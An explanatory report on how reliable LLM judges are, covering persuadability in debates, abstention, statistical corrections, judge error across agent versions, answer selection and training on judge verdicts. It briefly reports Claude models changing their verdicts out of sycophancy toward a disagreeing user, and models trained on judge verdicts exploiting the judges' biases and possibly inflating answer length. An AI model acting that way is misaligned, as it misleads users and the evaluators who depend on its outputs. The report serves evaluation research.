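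Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each of them win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for two advocates as

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins for each advocate and *n* is the number of cases between them. If one advocate wins 75% of the cases, *p* is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, *p* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more persuasive advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time. In the most unequal pairings, its share of wins ranged from 63% to 91%.

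For questions that have a right answer, this measure limits how accurate a judge can be. If a judge sides with the stronger advocate 90% of the time, and that advocate is on the wrong side in half the cases, the judge must side with it in at least 80% of those cases. Its accuracy can't exceed 60%. In general,

highest possible accuracy = 1 − *p*.

A low *p* doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. A judge that tosses a coin has a *p* of 0 and is right half the time.

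Suttle and Lillis therefore ran a second test with an argument for only one side. Each judge decided a case from the facts alone, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against. In one version, the judge received the case and the argument in a new request. In the other, the conversation also contained its earlier answer.

| Judge | Wins for the stronger advocate, most unequal pairing | Changes its verdict after a one-sided argument | The same, with its earlier answer shown |
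|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 82% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% | 77% |

The first three rows show each judge with its higher reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the one-sided tests.

GPT-5 nano looks the least persuadable of these judges when it is given both sides, but a one-sided argument changed its verdict 82% of the time. Suttle and Lillis suggest that it couldn't identify the stronger of two opposing arguments and so decided more or less at random. Consistent with this, reversing the order of the parties changed its decision in 58% of cases, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user who saw only the first column might have thought the model was resistant to persuasion.

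Qwen3 32B changed its verdict after 93% of the one-sided arguments, so the same facts could lead it to either verdict in almost every case. Presenting both sides at least forces such a judge to compare two arguments, but the more persuasive advocate still has a large advantage.

The two Claude models were more easily swayed when they saw their own earlier answer. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% of cases when it saw that answer and 11% when it didn't; for Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 75% and 44%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. In a continuing conversation, the argument comes from a user who disagrees with the model, while in a new request it is only part of the case. Someone who wants Claude's opinion of a counterargument will therefore get a more independent verdict by starting a new conversation.

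### Whether better arguments deserved to win

A judge should change its verdict in response to a relevant precedent, but not because an argument is well phrased. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these two influences by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real parties had made. The summary should have helped if legal content influenced the judges. When GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 argued against itself before four judges, the version with the summary won 51% to 68% of the cases in all eight comparisons, though only one result was statistically significant on its own. Legal content thus seems to have had some influence, but most of the gap between strong and weak advocates probably had other causes.

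Human opinion is little help in deciding which arguments deserved to win. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, not much more than chance. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the judges did. The judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The judges evidently responded to something that mattered less to the graduates.

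The number of arguments may be one such feature. Qwen3 8B, with reasoning, sided with the advocate who made more separate points in 59% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 43% to 45% of cases, so it tended to prefer the advocate who made fewer. If the number of points alone were a sign of quality, the two judges should lean the same way. However, an advocate may make more points because its side has a stronger case, so these figures don't prove that the number itself influenced either judge.

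None of this shows whether debate makes judges more accurate, because the cases have no undisputed right answer. Suttle and Lillis chose such cases because persuasion matters most when either outcome is defensible. To test accuracy, one could use questions with known answers and have the same model argue both sides, which would reduce the difference in skill between advocates. Debate would have helped if judges picked the right answer much more often than the wrong one, and more often than they did without arguments.

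### When to give no verdict

The appeals in this study are also cases where an LLM judge might reasonably refuse to choose. The prompt didn't allow this, and most LLM judges had clear preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning significantly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases, but that party had won in only 6 of those 13. Gemini 3 Pro favoured one party in 12 cases and agreed with the court in 6. The court's majority isn't necessarily right about a disputed question, but a user who saw only the LLM judges' consistent verdicts wouldn't learn that senior judges had disagreed.

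A judge may have either of two reasons to abstain. The evidence may be balanced, as with two equivalent summaries or a legal question on which experts are divided. Or the answer may be right or wrong, but the judge can't tell which because it lacks the necessary knowledge or the material omits the decisive fact. More evidence or a better judge can resolve the second kind of case, but in the first kind a confident verdict would be misleading however capable the judge is.

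Contradictory verdicts are one sign that a judge should abstain. In the example at the start of this section, the judge accepted one decision and rejected the other for 60 items, and was right about 55 of them. For the other 40, it accepted or rejected both. If forced to choose, it could only guess, and would get about 20 of those wrong. That would bring the total to about 25 errors, the same number expected from judging each item once with a randomly chosen decision. Presenting both decisions therefore doesn't reduce errors when the judge must choose, but it does identify 40 items that contain about 20 of the 25 expected errors.

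Whether to abstain on those items depends on the costs. If a wrong verdict costs five times as much as having a person review the item, a verdict is worthwhile only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right:

5 × (1 − probability of being right) < 1.

If one error counts as much as five human reviews, accepting a verdict without review is worthwhile only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. The consistent verdicts meet this condition, with 92% accuracy, but the contradictory ones don't, with 50%. Sending the 40 contradictory items to a person and accepting 5 errors among the rest is equivalent to 65 reviews, compared with 125 for the 25 errors made when the judge has to decide every item. This assumes that the person is always right. If experts would be as divided as the judge, a review may only confirm that the question is open.

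Tests of a judge should also cover its abstentions, because a judge that never gives a verdict makes no errors. For single answers, a test should report the share of items the judge decides and its accuracy on them, separately for correct and incorrect answers. Otherwise, a judge could look accurate by deciding the easy correct answers and abstaining on every near miss. For pairs, the test set should include some that are truly equivalent and some with a known difference, to compare how often the judge calls a tie in each group. A judge that calls ties on 89% of equivalent pairs is useful if it calls them on 10% of the others, but if it calls them on 85%, a tie is almost no evidence that the answers are equally good.

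## Using the scores of an imperfect judge

A judge can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Judge B from the earlier examples accepts 85% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. People use verdicts like these to estimate how often a system is right, to pick one answer out of several, and to train models.

### Estimating a success rate

If a share *x* of a system's answers is correct, Judge B accepts a share

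*y* = 0.85*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*).

Its acceptance rate is higher than the true success rate for systems that are right less than 57% of the time, and lower for better ones. Solving the equation for *x* gives

true rate = (observed acceptance − false acceptance rate) ÷ (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate).

An observed 78.5% therefore becomes (0.785 − 0.20) ÷ (0.85 − 0.20) = 90%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

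The denominator is Youden's J. If the two rates are known exactly, any J above zero is enough. In practice they are estimates, and dividing by J magnifies their errors. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[*y*(1 − *y*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *x*)² *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *m*₀ + *x*² *t*(1 − *t*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*t* − *f*),

where *t* and *f* are the true and false acceptance rates, *n* is the number of new answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers used to measure the judge.

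Suppose Judge B's rates come from 900 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and it then assesses 10,000 new answers from the same system. The corrected rate is 90%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. But if the 1,000 labelled answers were a random sample of the system's answers, they alone would give 90% with a margin of 1.9 points, so the 10,000 verdicts would not have improved the estimate.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the same number of human labels directly. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must have an accuracy above about 85%. At 90%, the correction is better only if the system's true success rate is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of responses, and none was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

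Very small samples can make the correction meaningless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of its judge's two rates on a film dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The correction can also be unreliable when the event being measured is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar pairs among 65,704. In an earlier test, the judge had wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar. Given its test results, if the judge called 5% of the pairs similar, the corrected share would be 2.2%. With one fewer mistake in the test, the corrected share would be 3.4%, and with one more it would be 0.9%.

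### When a new system makes different mistakes

The correction saves labelling only if the judge's rates from one system also hold for the next. Suppose a new system writes more convincing errors, and Judge B accepts 40% of them instead of 20%. If the system is right 70% of the time, the judge accepts

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 71.5%.

Correcting this with the old rates gives (0.715 − 0.20) ÷ 0.65 = 79%, which is 9 points too high, compared with 1.5 points for the raw figure.

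*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more serious case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. In its raw verdicts, Gemma 3 trailed by 11.5 points, and a correction that used the same rates for both models widened the gap to 21.8 points. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong winner. With separate rates for each model, the interval ran from −64 to +35 points, too wide to show which model was better.

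A shared correction can be wrong even when J is similar for both systems. On maths questions, the same judge had a J of 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, and the models' true success rates differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction gave a gap of 5.7 points. A judge that is more lenient toward one system can accept more of both its correct and its incorrect answers, which can leave J unchanged, so the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers are worth comparing separately across systems.

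### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption by starting from human labels on a random sample of the new system's own answers. The judge's verdicts only adjust for chance in the choice of sample:

estimate = share of the sample labelled correct + *λ* × (share of all answers accepted − share of the sample accepted).

Suppose the new system has written 10,000 answers, of which Judge B accepts 71.5%. People label 200 of them and find 136 correct (68%), while the judge accepts 140 of the same 200 (70%). The judge accepts a slightly smaller share of the sample than of the whole collection, so the sampled answers are probably a little worse than average. With *λ* set to 1, the estimate rises to 68% + (71.5% − 70%) = 69.5%.

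The original method always sets the weight *λ* to 1. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a later version, PPI++, adjusts the weight to make the estimate more precise. Here the best value is about 0.46, because Judge B has a J of only 0.45 on this system. The 200 human labels alone have a margin of error of 6.4 points. Adding the verdicts with a weight of 1 would increase it to 6.6, while the best weight reduces it to 5.7, about the same as 250 human labels alone would give. If a judge's verdicts are uninformative, the weight falls to about zero and the human labels determine the result.

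Even a better judge can reduce the number of human labels needed only to a limited extent. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that a judge no stronger than the system it assesses can't reduce that number by more than half. The labels must also be representative. If people label mostly the doubtful answers, or reuse labels from a worse system, the simple formula gives a biased estimate.

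In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at 13.7 points instead of the true 4.8. An unlucky choice of labelled questions could explain this, and the confidence interval, from 4.2 to 22.4 points, just included the true difference. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval started at 5.9 points and so excluded the true difference.

### How judge error changes between versions

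Developers often compare a new version of an agent with the old one by having the same judge score both. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether keeping the judge fixed makes the comparison fair. The main data came from 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which all used a simple programming agent called mini-SWE-agent but with different models, settings and versions. Li took each submission's proposed fixes for 250 software problems. The judges saw the problem and the fix, but not the tests, and decided whether the fix worked. The benchmark's tests determined whether each fix was labeled correct.

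Li planned to use four judges: GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. An outage at the provider stopped Claude after 7,653 of the 8,750 fixes. Before reading any verdicts on these fixes, Li restricted the main analysis to the other three judges. Gemini failed on seven fixes, which left 8,743 with verdicts from all three. The original plan required complete verdicts from all four judges, so its criteria could not be met as written. Li recorded the plan and the change in a private repository, so outsiders can't check the order of events.

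| Judge | False acceptance rate, median over agents | Lowest and highest | Correct fixes rejected, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% and 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% and 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% and 69.0% | 22.2% |

The judges' false acceptance rates rose with the ability of the agent, even when Li compared failed fixes for the same problem, so no single rate describes any of these judges. The rank correlation between ability and false acceptance rate averaged 0.82, and the rates for the better half of the agents were 21 to 26 percentage points higher than for the other half. The judges also accepted more of the better agents' correct fixes, but this increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling correct fixes from failed ones when the agent was strong.

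A follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, found the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.94, so the pattern isn't peculiar to mini-SWE-agent. Li designed the follow-up after seeing the first results and used the same 250 problems, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds on new ones.

It remains unclear why strong agents' failures are more convincing. Their failed fixes may be closer to a working solution. Li expected judges to accept more failed fixes for problems that other agents had solved, but they accepted fewer. Showing the judges the agent's own final message about its work had no clear effect, with an average change in false acceptance of between −1.5 and +0.6 points.

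This benchmark is known to have faulty tests, so some of the apparent false acceptances may be correct fixes that failed those tests. GPT-5.5, which saw the official fix and the tests' requirements, rated as correct 41 of 175 failed fixes that most judges had accepted. The proportion was about the same for strong and weak agents, so wrong labels don't seem to explain the pattern, but no human reviewers have checked this.

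For 20 pairs of old and new versions, Li compared the judges' estimate of the improvement with the tests' estimate. The average error was 3.8 points, while half of the true differences were below 5 points. In 8 of 60 comparisons, the judge found a significant improvement when the tests were inconclusive, and in 3 it missed an improvement that the tests had found. In one pair, the new version's solve rate was 0.4 points lower, but GPT-5 mini put it 8.0 points ahead and GPT-6 Sol 9.6. No judge confidently reversed a difference that the tests had established. Li also simulated judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent, and they produced even more disagreements with the tests about whether a new version was better. The 11 disagreements alone therefore don't prove that the real judges treated versions differently. The direct comparisons of false acceptance are better evidence of that.

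Correcting the new version's score with the old version's rates made the estimate worse in 59 of the 60 comparisons and increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges' median J was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied every difference in error rates by about three to five. Random error in the measured rates also contributed, but it less than doubled the error in the simulations, whereas the error in the real data grew by a factor of 5.2. The error rose much less for Claude, from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the part it completed.

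Li also used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Two agents from 2024, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, attempted 155 airline and retail tasks four times each, and all four judges scored the resulting 1,240 conversations. The benchmark counts a conversation as successful if the database ends in the right state. By this measure, GPT-4o did 9 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the retail tasks. Three judges also scored it lower but overstated the gap, while GPT-6 Sol scored it 17.8 points higher.

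The reversal may be partly because the judges and the benchmark defined success differently. The retail policy forbids an agent to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o did it 0.5 times. The benchmark's scoring doesn't include this rule, but the judges were told to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. It may have been right to object, but doing so made its verdicts a poor estimate of the benchmark's success rate. The other two-thirds of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations need another explanation.

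The evidence was weaker in a third collection of 1,106 expert-labelled attempts by four web-browsing agents. Only 5 of 14 LLM judges had error rates that clearly depended on the agent, and using one agent's error rates for another increased the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

Li recommends checking both versions on the same random tasks with tests or human experts, then using PPI++ to add the judge's verdicts. This gives reliable intervals in most of Li's simulations but saves little labelling. With 80 labelled tasks from SWE-bench, the verdicts narrowed the interval from 14.9 to 14.2 points. Two versions tend to succeed on the same tasks, so only the few tasks where their results differ help show which is better, and the judges did worse on those. If two versions differ on a quarter of tasks and by 5 points overall, Li calculates that a 300-task benchmark needs about 217 labelled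 tasks without a judge and 202 with one.

### Selecting an answer

Some systems write several answers and return one that a judge accepts. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct. In 1,000 attempts, Judge B accepts 85 of the 100 correct answers and 180 of the 900 incorrect ones, so only 32% of the accepted answers are correct. A system that keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer is therefore right 32% of the time. Allowing more attempts makes the system more likely to find an answer the judge accepts, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct.

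| Chance that an attempt is correct | Average attempts until one is accepted | Chance that the accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 32% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 81% |
| 90% | 1.3 | 97% |

Acceptance by Judge B multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.85 ÷ 0.20 = 4.25. Raising the chance that an answer is correct from 10% to 90% requires multiplying the odds by 81. A judge that accepts 85% of correct answers would need a false acceptance rate of about 1% to do this. A judge used to select answers therefore needs to be most accurate on hard questions, where judges also tend to be least reliable.

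If the judge gives scores, a stricter cut-off can help. Judge C, from the earlier example, gives its top score to 50% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. Accepting only top scores raises the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 53%, but takes about 10.5 attempts on average. More attempts can't raise that chance further, because there is no higher cut-off.

The 32% is also based on the assumption that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that the system always answers the same tenth of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. After one attempt per question, 32% of the accepted answers are again correct. If the system keeps trying until the judge accepts something, it eventually returns an answer to every question, and only 10% of them are correct. More attempts lower accuracy here because each one is another chance for the judge to accept a wrong answer.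 Limiting the number of attempts and returning no answer when the judge rejects them all reduces this problem.

### Training on the verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Suppose Judge B gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each one it rejects. If its mistakes are random, every incorrect answer has the same 20% chance of acceptance. The average reward is 0.85 for correct answers and 0.20 for incorrect ones. The mistakes make learning slower and less steady, but correct answers still get a higher reward on average, as they would with any J above zero.

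Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If Judge B always accepts one kind of incorrect answer, that kind earns the full reward every time, so optimisation can favour it. The false acceptance rate may then rise during training, and a test on answers from the untrained model won't detect the increase.

Plesner and colleagues cite experiments of both kinds. In one, random errors in up to 20% of program test results lowered the trained model's performance by only about 1 point. In another, models trained on the verdicts of LLM judges learned to exploit the judges' biases.

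Their own experiments used real judges, whose mistakes are probably partly random and partly systematic. They screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 to train small Qwen3 models on HealthBench, also using some of the 12 on legal and financial questions. The judges applied expert rubrics to eight answers per question. Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained models on other questions. The table shows each training judge's accuracy as an F1 score, measured against these three models, and the trained models' HealthBench scores out of 100.

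| Training judge | Agreement (F1) | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 33 | 38 | 29 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 46 | not available | not available |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 45 | 39 | 32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 42 | 41 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 37 | 36 | 26 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 34 | 17 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 11 | 13 | 11 |

The results for Qwen3 8B strongly support using cheap judges. Gemma 4 26B produced almost the same score as Grok 4.20, which cost about ten times as much in the screening. Across all the medical, legal and financial tests of Qwen3 8B, training with Gemma 4 26B gave scores 1 point below those from the best judge in each test and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 tasks with Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 at the more careful settings used for the final scores.

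A judge that makes many errors might still train a model well. The training method compares the eight answers to each question with each other, so a judge that is equally lenient toward all of them does no harm. The rubrics also average 11 to 18 criteria per question, so a mistake on one criterion usually changes an answer's score only a little. Agreement on single criteria doesn't measure how well the judge ranks whole answers, which may be why it predicted the training results poorly.

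The case is weaker for the smaller models. GPT-OSS-20B had the second-highest agreement in the table, but training with it lowered both smaller models' scores. Training with LFM2 24B left the smallest model almost unusable, with answers about one word fragment long. Training with Qwen3 8B failed for all three sizes, even though that judge's agreement equalled Gemma 4 26B's, and Plesner and colleagues couldn't explain why. A cheap judge can clearly be good enough, but we can't predict which ones will be from their price or their agreement with a stronger judge.

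They also chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, so its average gap of 1 point is probably smaller than a developer could expect when choosing a judge before training. They didn't repeat runs under controlled conditions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. They didn't train any model with Opus, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, so the study doesn't show how much the most expensive judges would have improved the results.

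The final scores came from LLM judges, which may share some of the training judges' systematic errors. On the legal and financial questions, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to almost 5,000, the maximum allowed, and in some runs up to 96% of answers were cut off. The longer answers may be more complete, or the judges may have rewarded length for its own sake. Plesner and colleagues didn't test for this. Human experts could settle it by comparing answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. Interventional transfer, which edits answers to suit one rubric and scores them on another, could give a warning before any training.

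### What to re-test and when

A judge needs re-testing whenever the judge, the answering system or the questions change. Old labelled answers are enough to detect a change in the judge, but they can't reveal that a new system makes different mistakes.

| What has changed | What to test | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or settings | The stored set of labelled answers | None |
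| The system that writes the answers | A random sample of the new system's answers | Needed |
| The kind of question | A random sample of answers to the new questions | Needed |
| The definition of "correct" | The stored set, after people have relabelled it | Needed |
| A model in training | A random sample of its latest answers, several times during the run | Needed |

Providers can change a model without notice, so it makes sense to run the stored set at regular intervals too, such as once a month, and before any important decision. Some verdicts will differ each time. When Li had three judges reassess 100 fixes with the same prompt, they repeated 86% to 91% of their verdicts. Running the set twice on the first day shows how much variation is normal, and a later difference well above that is a reason to investigate.

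Random samples of new answers require more labeling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a judge's false acceptance rate from 20% to 40%, people need about 40 incorrect answers. If one answer in ten is incorrect, they have to label about 400 random answers to find that many. They can collect these over several months for a system with few users, but may need a new sample every week for one that handles thousands of cases a day. It is better to schedule samples by the number of answers that would go unchecked between them than by the calendar alone.

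Fiedler recommends publishing both of the judge's rates with their confidence intervals, and stating whether the scores are corrected and which system's answers were used to estimate the rates. A report comparing two systems should give the rates for each. If the rates clearly differ between the systems, or J is low, evaluators should make a weaker claim or collect more labels, because choosing the correction that gives the most pleasing result would only hide the problem.

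Which individual cases people should review depends on how often the system is right. If a wrong verdict costs as much as five human reviews, as assumed earlier, a verdict can go unreviewed only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. The table applies this rule to Judge B.

| Share of answers that are correct | Chance that an acceptance is right | Chance that a rejection is right | Send to people |
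|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 37% | Rejected answers |
| 50% | 81% | 84% | Neither, though acceptances only just pass |
| 10% | 32% | 98% | Accepted answers |

The same judge, with the same rates, therefore needs opposite rules for easy and hard questions, and a system that handles both needs a separate rule for each. The threshold for accepting an answer should also be higher when a wrong acceptance would do far more harm than a wrong rejection, as when an agent is about to change a patient's medication.

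People should also review contradictory or unreadable verdicts, questions unlike any in the test set, and a few randomly chosen cases that the rule would have let through. Without the random cases, nobody would see the errors that the judge confidently accepts, and the next estimate of its false acceptance rate would come only from cases that already looked suspicious.
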